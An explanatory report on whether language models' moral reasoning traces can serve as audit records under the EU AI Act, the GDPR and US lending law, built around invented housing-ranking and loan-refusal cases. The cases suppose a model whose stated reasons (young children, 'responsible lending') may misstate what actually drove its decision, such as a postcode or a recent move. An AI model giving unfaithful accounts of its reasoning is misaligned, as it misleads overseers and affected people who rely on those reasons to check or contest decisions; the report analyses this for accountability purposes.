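# Moral reasoning traces as an audit record for regulators

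## What is a moral reasoning trace, and what is an audit record for?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies and public bodies have begun to use these models, or are considering using them, in decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan, a benefit payment or a place to sleep. Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering. This text is called a reasoning trace, or, among researchers, also a chain of thought. A moral reasoning trace weighs ethical considerations such as need, fairness or harm.

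Regulators and courts have long demanded records from the people and organisations that make decisions. A model that writes out a moral reasoning trace seems to supply such a record without extra work. Whether it does depends on how the model produces the trace and what the record is for.

### How a model produces a trace

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. That text includes what the model has already written, so reasoning that comes before the answer becomes part of the input the model uses to compute the answer.

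*CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explainable AI for mobile networks, puts this as an equation. Write $x$ for the input, $t$ for the trace and $y$ for the answer. Then

$$p(t, y \mid x) = p(t \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, t)$$

The model draws a trace $t$ given the input $x$, then draws an answer given both. Because the answer depends on $t$, the trace can be one of its causes, whereas a justification written afterwards cannot. But the answer also depends directly on $x$, so the equation allows a model to base its answer on some detail of the input, whatever the trace contains. *CRAFT* therefore claims only that a trace "can be causally upstream" of the answer.

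### Four texts that people call "the reasoning"

The raw trace is the text the model generates before its answer. Many recent models mark it off from the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a format in which the reasoning appears between an opening and a closing tag, followed by the final answer. An organisation that runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on its own machines can save this text in full, but customers of the big American providers cannot get it. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. OpenAI does not expose its models' raw reasoning either, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an interface that outputs only summaries.

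These customers can therefore read at most a provider's summary of the reasoning. For Claude, a different model from the one that did the reasoning writes the summary, and newer Claude models return an empty field unless the customer asks for it. OpenAI also sends summaries only on request, and Google warns developers that one may be missing, for instance because the model reasoned too little to summarise. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the model is asked for the capital of France. The summary runs to several sentences, including one about adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is only "The capital of France is Paris." Customers also receive an encrypted version of the reasoning, which they can store and send back but cannot read, so an auditor who wanted the original would have to ask the provider for it.

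A rationale is a justification that the model writes for its reader as part of the answer. A deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, can get one by asking in the prompt for a decision and reasons. The rationale may differ from the trace because only the rationale is written for a reader. The order of the request also matters, because a model asked for its decision first writes its reasons with that decision already in the text.

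Someone may also request an explanation later, perhaps months later, after a complaint. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) includes prompts that show how such an explanation can have little to do with the original decision. One prompt gives a model a question and an answer and tells it to "explain why this predicted answer is correct". Another asks for reasons why an answer might be correct and, in the same reply, reasons why it might be incorrect. The output can help a person judge the answer on its merits, but it is very weak evidence of how the answer came about. The model that writes it may not be the model that gave the answer.

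### What "structured" means

A trace is structured if it follows fixed steps or fields. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, instructed models to work through moral scenarios in exactly four steps:

1. identify the key moral issue;
2. consider the intentions and context of the action;
3. evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives;
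4. integrate the analysis into a final moral judgment.

The models returned this as JSON, a plain-text format with named fields. Each step had a field for its explanation. A field for the final answer followed the steps, and then one for a justification of two or three sentences, so the same file held text written before and after the answer.

The number four comes from a trial in which Huang and colleagues let six OpenAI models use as many steps as they needed. Of 1,798 responses, 60.9% had four steps. The researchers then grouped the step descriptions by similarity and reworded them to avoid terms such as "duties" or "consequences", which might have steered a model towards one ethical theory. They regard four steps as the models' natural way of dividing up a moral question. That seems a little generous, because the trial prompt contained a sample of the format, so the models were to some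 extent following a structure people had given them. GPT-4o reused the sample's labels for the first three steps in 261 of its 280 four-step responses.

A form appeals to auditors because its fields line up across thousands of cases, software can search them, and a missing step is easy to spot. Models also comply readily, and only two of the 1,800 trial requests failed to yield usable JSON. But filling in the form doesn't make its contents true, and the steps tended to sound ethical whether or not the final answer was right. Models that reason out of sight before they respond fill in the four steps after that hidden trace, so the form is closer to a rationale than to the trace itself.

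### One housing place, two applicants

The example used from here on is invented. A city has one emergency housing place available and uses a language model to rank the applicants. This resembles real experiments. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had several models rank households from the records of homeless services in St. Louis by comparing two households at a time. The rankings differed between runs of the same model, between models, and from the vulnerability scores such services use.

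Suppose that the invented city runs an open-weight model on its own machines, with no hidden reasoning before the four steps, and keeps everything the model writes. Comparing applicants A and B, the model produces this trace:

> 1. Issue: One emergency place is free and two households qualify for it.
> 2. Intentions and context: Both applicants must leave their current accommodation by Friday. Applicant A is a single adult who has waited eleven weeks. Applicant B is a parent with children aged two and four who has waited six weeks.
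> 3. Perspectives: A has waited longer and could fairly object if B goes first. Nights without shelter carry a serious health risk for B's children.
> 4. Judgment: The risk to the young children outweighs A's longer wait, so B should rank above A.

A housing officer would probably find this trace reasonable. Every fact in it matches the application forms, but the forms also give the postcode of each applicant's last settled address, which the trace leaves out. Perhaps the model learned from its training data to rank people from A's district lower. In that case B might have come first even without children, and the sentences about them wouldn't explain the ranking. Or perhaps the postcode had no effect and the children decided it, but the officer would read the same four steps either way.

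A trace or rationale is faithful if the reasons it states are the reasons that produced the output. If the postcode story is true, the city's trace is unfaithful, even though it contains no false statement about A or B. It would be a post hoc rationalisation, a justification of the kind people also write after a decision is settled. A trace that comes before the answer can still be a rationalisation if the computation already favoured B before the first word of step 1.

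A counterfactual test might separate the two stories, which reading the trace more closely will not do. The test would rerun the case with only A's postcode changed and see whether the ranking changes. Checking the model for consistency would not be enough, because a model that marked down the same district every time could pass. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's comparisons run in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, and how far whole rankings shift between runs. They point out that these measures cannot detect a judge that is consistently biased.

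### What people use an audit record for

An audit record is material an organisation keeps so that someone can later examine a decision or a system. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) start from a standard account of accountability, in which one party owes another an explanation of its conduct and may face consequences. The listener might be a court, a regulator, a professional peer, an elected body or the person affected, and each needs different information. Cobbe and colleagues ask that a record be relevant to its users, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. They also warn against recording indiscriminately, since too much information can hide a problem just as too little can.

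One use of a record is to reconstruct events. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, define an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical changes to the people who approved them. In their example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which model version, prompt template and settings were active, who approved the deployment, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. A reasoning trace would contain none of this. If the city's supplier had changed the model the day before A applied, the four steps would not show it.

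Regulators also use records to check compliance, by comparing what happened with what the rules allow. The trace can help somewhat with this. If it openly cited a forbidden ground, an inspector would have a lead, and if the city's policy gave no priority to families, step 4 would look like a departure from that policy. Finding no forbidden ground in the trace would be much less useful to the inspector.

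Discrimination usually shows up as a pattern across many cases. To find it, a regulator needs the inputs and outcomes for hundreds or thousands of applicants, including their postcodes, so that it can compare results across districts. The word "postcode" appears nowhere in the city's traces, so an inspector might wrongly conclude that postcodes did not affect the decisions. Cobbe and colleagues point out more generally that an incomplete record can mislead by suggesting that a problem lies in the wrong place.

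Assigning responsibility requires records of the choices people made. The supplier chose the training data, someone at the city left the postcode in the form, a manager approved the system and an officer accepted the ranking. The trace covers none of these choices, because people made them before the model received the case or after it produced the ranking. Cobbe and colleagues stress that problems often originate outside the model, in a system's purpose or the assumptions behind it.

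Finally, a record lets the person affected contest the decision. If the city tells A that B ranked higher because B has young children, A can dispute the facts or argue that eleven weeks of waiting should count for more. But if the real reason was the postcode, A won't know to challenge it. An unfaithful reason may leave A worse off than no reason at all, because it leads A to appeal on the wrong grounds. Contesting a decision is also harder when the ranking is computed from comparisons between pairs of applicants. In their St. Louis experiment, Pokharel and colleagues sampled about 40% of all possible pairs, which for 100 applicants would be about 1,980 comparisons. Even if each comparison had its own trace, no single trace would explain why A finished fourteenth.

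### Where a trace fits among existing records

Four kinds of record come up repeatedly in the law, and they do different jobs.

| Record | What it is | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Log | An automatic record of events in a system, such as inputs, outputs, times and model version | An entry showing which model version compared A and B, when, on what data and with what result |
| Technical documentation | A description of a system's design, purpose and testing | The supplier's file on training data, intended use and test results |
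| Statement of reasons | The explanation a decision-maker must give for a decision, addressed to the person affected or to a reviewing body | The letter that tells A why B got the place |
| Administrative record | The material before a public body when it decided, on which a court reviews the decision | The application forms, the city's housing policy, the ranking and anything else the officer considered |

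Logs are the most mechanical of these. The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, describes them as the "automatic recording of events", as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reports that current logs typically hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors. It argues that this is too little where people and models work together, because many failures come from confusion over who was meant to check what. Technical documentation, by contrast, mostly describes a system at one point in time, so Ojewale and colleagues call it static. It cannot show what happened to A on a particular afternoon.

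A moral reasoning trace has features of each of these categories. Software can save it automatically, like a log entry, but it reads like a statement of reasons. If the officer looked at it before deciding, it may also belong in the administrative record. This overlap makes it easy to overestimate what the trace can prove. A secure log can establish that a certain version of the model produced those four steps at a certain time, but not that B came first because of the children.

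Does the law require the city to keep a trace like this one, or to give it to anyone? And is the trace true? That is, was B ranked ahead of A because of the children or because of the postcode?

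## What records and explanations does EU law require?

The EU AI Act requires records of designs, tests, risks and events, but EU law does not specifically require the city to produce or keep a moral reasoning trace. The Act also gives people in A's position a right to an explanation, though lawyers can argue about when that right takes effect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already binds the city. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has interpreted it to give people the right to learn the principles "actually applied" to their data, and an unfaithful trace would probably not meet that standard.

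If the city were in an EU country, its ranking tool would almost certainly be a high-risk system. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers tools that public authorities use to grant essential benefits and services, and the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) mention housing assistance. The Act exempts some tools that do only narrow or preparatory work, but never tools that profile people, and comparing households' needs from their files looks like profiling. Under the Act, the supplier is the provider and the city is the deployer. If the city had built the tool itself around a downloaded model, it would be both provider and deployer.

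### The AI Act, duty by duty

A moral reasoning trace has a different standing under each of the main duties.

| Provision | What it requires | Standing of a moral reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | The provider describes design, data, testing and limits before the system goes on the market | Not required; samples may be useful |
| Article 12: logs | The system can record events automatically | Permitted, not required |
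| Article 13: information for deployers | Deployers can interpret the output and use it properly | Useful, with a warning about its limits |
| Article 14: human oversight | People can understand, override and stop the system | Useful, but can mislead |
| Articles 18, 19 and 26: retention | Documentation for ten years, logs for at least six months | No retention period of its own |
| Article 27: fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some other deployers assess risks before first use | Beside the point |
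| Articles 74 and 77: authorities' access | Regulators can obtain documents and data, and in some cases tests | Not required; available to them if someone kept it |
| Article 86: right to explanation | The deployer explains a decision to the person affected | Useful as raw material, not required |

Annex IV requires the provider to document the designers' reasons for key design choices, including "the rationale and assumptions made", along with the system's general logic and its tests for discriminatory effects. For the housing tool, the file ought to explain why the model receives old postcodes. A few sample traces could illustrate how the tool handles typical cases, but an inspector would learn more from the results of tests that alter the postcodes.

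The Annex IV requirement that comes closest to the workings of a system is a description of how its software components fit together. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the result is a general diagram, which the provider draws up before anyone uses the system.

A trace fits Article 13 better. The instructions for use must describe, where applicable, any features that help explain the output, and the four steps are an obvious candidate. If the supplier presents them that way, it should also tell the city that the steps may omit factors that affected the ranking. The Act does not explicitly require this warning, but Article 13 requires the supplier to disclose the system's known limitations.

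Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. A trace could help the housing officer interpret the output, since the officer might notice if the trace gave the wrong ages for B's children. But it could also make it harder to stay aware of automation bias, because the officer sees a sensible argument about young children and has no cue to ask about postcodes. The city would have better evidence of oversight if it logged when the officer opened the case, what was on the screen and whether the officer changed the ranking.

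Article 27 requires the city to assess, before first using the tool, who it may harm, how oversight will work and how people can complain. The assessment concerns groups and procedures, so the trace of one comparison has no role in it. The assessment would also be a good time for the city to ask why the form includes the postcode.

### Does Article 12 require reasons as well as events?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act can plausibly be read to require logs that record the reasons for a decision. Article 12(2) ties logging to traceability, and *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) lists the purposes that logs must serve: identifying risks, monitoring a system after it goes on the market and monitoring it in use. The Act's idea of risk includes risks to fundamental rights, so one could argue that a log cannot expose discrimination against candidate A if it leaves out why candidate B came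 first. Recital 71, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces, slightly supports this reading because it treats "comprehensible information" about how systems perform as essential to traceability. EU courts often interpret a provision by its purpose, so a regulator could credibly make this case.

The wording weighs against that reading. The same recital treats technical documentation and logs separately, and for logs it mentions only "the automatic recording of events". Where the legislators wanted particular content in a log, they listed it, as Article 12(3) does for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must cover the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The list does not include why the system found a match. Mahale notes that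 the Act prescribes no minimum log content for any other use in Annex III, and the word "reasoning" does not appear in its provisions on high-risk documentation and record-keeping.

The argument from purpose is also insufficient, because the inputs and outcomes that reveal discrimination across many applicants are themselves events.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) favors richer records but does not read Article 12 as requiring them. It argues that a log can satisfy the article's recording duty and still be useless for supervision because nobody can interpret it. It treats Article 14 as the stronger basis for demanding an interpretable record, which would count as evidence of oversight but would not fulfill the oversight duty. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also treats recording and oversight as separate duties.

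Article 12 does not stop a provider from logging traces, and the city's log would probably include them anyway because the four steps are part of the model's output. A regulator could fairly insist on traces in one situation, when the supplier's plan for human oversight relies on officers reading them. Nobody can check how that oversight worked without the text the officers read. The trace would then matter because it influenced a person, whether or not it matched the model's computation.

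Technical standards could still settle what a log must contain. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. But the Commission's instructions for the logging standard, 32 words long by Mahale's count, only require the standards bodies to cover the elements of Article 12. Mahale calls this circular, which seems right.

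CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written for the Act, which covers quality management. The others were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Two of them, the European draft prEN 18229-1 and the international draft ISO/IEC 24970, concern logging. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that both serve Article 12 and that neither was final.

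The public descriptions of these drafts are about events. VDE, a German engineering association, lists the topics of the European draft as logging implementation, the choice of events, monitoring, instructions for use and biometric identification. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international standard as covering "logging of events in AI systems". Neither mentions reasoning traces. The full European text may cover more, but Mahale notes that drafts at that stage are not public.

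Official guidance is also limited. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists guidelines published by the summer of 2026, but they cover other matters, such as prohibited practices and the labelling of AI-generated content. A draft on classifying high-risk systems was out for consultation. The amended Article 96 still requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include logging and oversight.

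### How long records last and who can see them

The supplier must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The minimum for logs is only six months, and the supplier and the city must each keep only the logs they control. If A learns of the postcode problem eight months after losing the place, the general description of the tool will still exist, but the record of the comparison between A and B might be gone, along with any trace stored in it. The city may keep logs for longer if its purpose justifies that, but data protection law limits how long it can hold personal data, and the four steps contain a lot of it.

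Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators under the Act, can examine the technical documentation and the data that the provider used for training and testing. They can demand source code only when checks based on the other material have proved insufficient. Article 21 also gives them access to logs, but the provider largely decides how detailed those logs are, so they may contain very little. A regulator could ask for any traces the city kept, but their absence would not in itself breach the Act.

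Article 77 gives bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, their own way to request documents. Under the 2026 amendments, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), their requests now go through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer where necessary. If the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination took place, the body can ask that authority to organise a technical test of the system. This is probably the most valuable power in the Act for the postcode question, because it makes a counterfactual test possible.

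Some countries have no regulator yet. When the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its overview, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of their contact points without qualification. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had done so subject to final national decisions.

A different regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, supervises the provider of most systems in which the same company developed both the model and the product. It can order the company to give access to a system, explain it, and keep any data and documents the Office considers necessary. Such orders could in principle cover the raw reasoning that the large American providers withhold from their customers. They would not help with the city's tool, because its supplier built it on someone else's open-weight model.

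Companies and public bodies should be careful how they describe a trace to any of these regulators, because the Act provides for fines for supplying incorrect or misleading information in reply to an official request. The city can accurately describe the four steps as a record of what the model wrote. But if it presents them as the reason B came first, when the real reason was the postcode, it has given the regulator a false explanation.

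Suppliers have a separate duty to investigate the causes of serious incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the definition of a serious incident, which includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the housing tool could qualify. The supplier could not then alter the tool in a way that might affect later investigation of the causes without first informing the authorities. Mahale observes that the Act does not specify a record on which to base such an investigation.

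### When the duties begin

Most of these requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the core rules on high-risk systems. The legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, such as the housing tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The postponement covers Articles 11 to 14, 18, 19, 21, 26 and 27.

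The city may have even longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already in service before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the city introduces its tool in spring 2027 and the supplier doesn't significantly change the design, neither has to meet the logging duty until that deadline. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change and end the grace period.

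### Does the right to an explanation already apply?

Article 86 lies outside the postponed chapter. The general starting date in Article 113 is 2 August 2026, and the amended list of exceptions does not mention Article 86. A law firm's client alert, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that all provisions not already in force or postponed began to apply on that date. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* also gives August 2026 as the starting date. Mahale uses the same date to argue that for about sixteen months people have a right to an explanation, but nobody has a duty to keep the records that could support one.

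This reading of Article 113 is correct, but Articles 86 and 6 make it doubtful that A could enforce the right today. Article 86 covers decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6 is the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum confirms that the postponement includes the classification rules, so the city could argue that its tool will not be a high-risk system in law until December 2027. A could reply that Annex III describes the uses in plain words, which a court can apply without Article 6. That reply is decent for the housing tool but weaker for systems that might fall under the exemption for narrow tasks, because that exemption is also in Article 6.

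Article 111(2) is the bigger obstacle. Apart from the prohibited practices, it limits how the whole Regulation applies to operators, including deployers, of systems that predate the new deadline. Any Annex III system in use in December 2026 predates December 2027, so on a literal reading Article 86 binds almost no deployer yet. A's lawyer would object that this leaves the August 2026 date with practically no effect, and courts dislike interpretations that do this. But the legislators may have overlooked Article 86 when they moved the deadline.

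There seems to be no ruling or official guidance on the point. Formally, the right has applied since August 2026, but a cautious adviser would tell A not to rely on it alone. Even on the generous reading, A may have a right to ask about a system that the AI Act doesn't yet require the city to mention. The deployer's duty under Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them doesn't apply until December 2027.

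Under Article 86, the city would owe A a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Mahale argues that this does not cover how the system produced its output. If so, the city's explanation could be that a model ranked the applicants, an officer approved the ranking, and the risk to young children weighed most.

Mahale's reading fits the wording, but it is hard to apply when the officer accepts the ranking as given. The main elements of the officer's decision are then the factors that produced the model's ranking, and under the recitals the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. If A's postcode affected the ranking and no one mentions it, A cannot contest its use. Lawyers see room for dispute here. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal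 opinion on the website of Austria's social ministry, devotes 60 pages to this one Article.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as the GDPR does for decisions that a machine makes alone.

### When a ranking counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to these decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

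The city would say that an officer makes its decisions. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar defence in SCHUFA (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a debt. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA, citing trade secrecy, told her only in broad terms how it calculated scores. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

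The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges were worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would owe no explanation and the bank would not have the information to give one.

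The ruling does not fit the housing case exactly, because there the same body runs the model and employs the officer. Its logic still suggests that A's rights depend in practice on how often officers depart from the ranking. If they nearly always accept it, the ranking is the decision in substance and A can invoke Article 15(1)(h). If they read the files and regularly reverse the order, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, and A would need Article 86 or the city's separate duty under administrative law to give reasons. The city's records of overrides would be much better evidence of how officers use the ranking than any trace.

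### Could an unfaithful trace satisfy the GDPR?

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an unfavourable automated credit assessment. The customer wanted to know how the credit agency had reached its result. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to obtain that result.

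The judgment also requires the explanation to be concise and intelligible, so the agency could not just hand over a formula or a detailed account of every step in the processing. The explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the system used, and it is required even when the processing is complex. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

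Suppose that the postcode, rather than the reasoning in the city's trace, decided the ranking. If the city based its explanation on the trace's four steps, it would tell A that B's children made the difference. That explanation would be concise and easy to understand, but it would fail on the plain meaning of "actually applied" because it would describe a principle that the system did not apply. The city's good faith would not change this, because the test concerns what happened to A's data, and the GDPR makes the city responsible for being able to demonstrate compliance.

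The trace may fall short even if the children really were the deciding factor. The model received A's postcode with the rest of the form, so there is a good argument that the system "used" it, whether or not it affected the decision. The postcode would appear in a complete log of the input but not in the four steps. The four steps also lack the comparison the Court suggested, which would require a counterfactual test. The Court probably had credit scores in mind rather than language models, but its suggestion suits the housing case well.

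One could defend the city by reading "principles" more loosely. The city might explain that the tool weighs urgency, waiting time and risk to children, as its instructions direct, without detailing each comparison. That could be acceptable if tests showed that the tool generally follows those instructions. Without such tests, the city would be describing its instructions rather than the model's behavior.

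Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, argue that computational argumentation, in which software explicitly represents reasons for and against a conclusion, best fits the explanation duties in the GDPR and the AI Act. When such software derives its conclusion from those reasons by fixed rules, anyone can check that the stated reasons produced it. The city's trace also sets waiting time against the children's safety, but no rule forces the language model to derive its ranking from those sentences.

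### Trade secrets, and A's access to the trace itself

The supplier may object to the city revealing how the tool works, but under Dun & Bradstreet Austria it cannot decide for itself what to withhold. An organisation that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A country cannot make a rule that trade secrets generally override the right of access. The ruling does not guarantee that A will see the supplier's prompts or test results.

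This would matter more if the city used one of the closed commercial models, because it would have no raw trace to give to A or to the authority. The city would still have to explain the principles the system applied, so it would need to test the system itself or have a contract that obliged the provider to help.

A might also ask for the trace as personal data. Article 15 gives people access to the personal data an organisation holds about them, which includes a saved trace's mention of A's eleven weeks of waiting. It is less clear whether A could also see the weighing in step 4. In YS (C-141/12, 2014), the Court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself the applicant's personal data, although the facts in it were. In Nowak (C-434/16, 2017), it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. A sentence ranking A below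 B because of B's children looks more like the examiner's comments, since it evaluates a person. The city would still have to protect B's privacy, and removing what steps 3 and 4 reveal about B's family might leave little for A to read.

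## What do United States accountability laws require companies to record?

The United States has no general law on automated decisions like the EU AI Act or the GDPR. It has older industry rules and newer state and city ones, and none of the main ones explicitly requires a company to save a reasoning trace. Lending law comes closest to addressing whether a trace is true, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, gives refused applicants a right to the actual reasons. Colorado and California mostly require notices and assessments, while New York City requires statistics on whom a hiring tool selects.

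| Law | Who records what | Who can see it | How long | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Lenders keep the application, the information used to evaluate it and the reasons for refusal | The applicant gets the reasons; regulators and courts can obtain the file | 25 months, generally 12 for business loans | Actual damages, plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual lawsuit |
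| Colorado's SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Developers and deployers keep records that demonstrate compliance | The person affected gets notices; the attorney general can investigate | Three years | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| California's rules on automated decisions, in stages from January 2026 | Businesses write a risk assessment | The state privacy agency gets a summary and can demand the full report | Five years, or longer if the processing continues | $2,500 per violation, $7,500 if intentional, before inflation adjustments |
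| New York City's Local Law 144, since July 2023 | Employers obtain a yearly bias audit | Anyone can read the summary | The summary stays public until six months after the tool's last use | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |

The chance of a penalty depends heavily on who can pursue one. A refused borrower has five years to sue under the ECOA, according to the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011), so a lender may destroy the file almost three years before that deadline. Colorado's new law gives individuals no right to sue. Only the attorney general can seek a fine, the maximum for which is given in ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, and until 2030 companies will usually get sixty days to fix a violation first. The New York figures come from a vendor's guide, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), which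 also reports that the State Comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective in December 2025.

### Regulation B and the duty to give the real reasons

Regulation B contains the detailed rules under the ECOA. A lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal, and must either give the specific reasons or explain how to request them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, publishes an official commentary on the regulation. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".

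The rule requires the stated reason to be faithful. A reason that is sensible and consistent with the file still breaches the rule if it did not produce the refusal. The commentary requires lenders to disclose the actual reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan, and gives "age of automobile" as an example. Under Appendix C to the regulation, a lender that ticks a reason on an official sample form does not comply if the listed reasons are not the factors it used.

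Accuracy matters because the rule is meant to help applicants understand why they were denied credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, which says applicants would benefit from knowing, for example, that they were denied because of a short residence in the area or a recent change of job. Someone who learns the real reason can correct a mistake or wait a year before applying again.

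The lender also has to give only the principal reasons, not a full account of how the model reached its answer. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Because the duty applies to the notice, a lender could comply even if the trace on file were completely unfaithful, provided it found the real reasons some other way. It would probably still have to keep that trace. Regulation B's retention rule covers recorded information used in evaluating an application, and a saved trace arguably qualifies because the model used it as input when writing its answer.

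With a traditional scorecard, a lender can calculate the actual reasons for denying credit. One method the commentary accepts compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose those people averaged 40 points for time at their address and 60 for income, and the applicant got 12 and 55. The gaps are 28 points and 5 points, so length of residence is the main reason. A language model doesn't assign points like these. Nothing in Regulation B lets a lender assume that the model's trace is accurate, even though it may seem a convenient substitute.

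The commentary to Regulation B expressly forbids a lender that uses a scoring system from leaving out a factor that was a principal reason for its decision. For "judgmental" systems, it requires only that the reasons relate to factors the person deciding actually reviewed. This test is looser, since a loan officer may review ten facts and refuse because of one. Regulation B classes anything other than a statistically sound scoring system as judgmental, so a lender might claim the looser test for a language model that reasons in prose. That argument seems weak, because the regulation requires the principal reasons under either kind of system, and if no person reviewed the file, the reasons can't relate to factors a person reviewed.

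### A refusal for "responsible lending"

Suppose a lender lets a language model decide on small personal loans. An applicant asks for $6,000. She has a steady job, and her application shows that she moved house two months ago. The model denies the loan. Its trace contains the argument that responsible lending means not offering credit that could leave a borrower in difficulty, that this applicant's circumstances appear unsettled, and that a refusal would protect her.

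The lender reruns the application, changing one fact at a time. The model approves the loan in 1 of 20 runs when the applicant has lived at the current address for two months, and in 19 of 20 when the applicant has lived there for four years. Raising income or cutting debt by a tenth makes almost no difference. The recent move was the main reason for the refusal, and the lender now has to write the notice.

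| Reason in the notice | Lawful? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Our responsible lending policy" | No | It names a policy and gives no specific reason |
| "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" | No | It is specific, but income did not drive the refusal |
| "Length of residence" | Yes | It names the factor that did |

The first notice fails because a reference to the lender's "internal standards or policies" is insufficient under section 1002.9(b)(2). The third almost exactly matches an example in the commentary, and the lender doesn't have to add that the period was too short. The second is probably the mistake a lender is most likely to make. If the lender asked a model to turn the trace into a specific reason for the customer, income would be a natural guess, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

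Regulation B excuses inadvertent errors only if they are mechanical, electronic or clerical and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent them. Even if it honestly believed the traces, a lender that copied reasons from them without ever testing them would struggle to show that it had such procedures.

Adding a loan officer changes which reasons the lender must give only if the officer makes part of the decision. Under the commentary, when an applicant fails at an automated stage, the reasons must come from that stage. When the automated stage leaves a case undecided and an officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from both the automated stage and the officer's review.

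### Which federal guidance still stands?

Two CFPB circulars explicitly applied these rules to AI until the Bureau withdrew them on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB told lenders not to use complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) addressed whether lenders using AI could rely on inaccurate reasons taken from sample forms.

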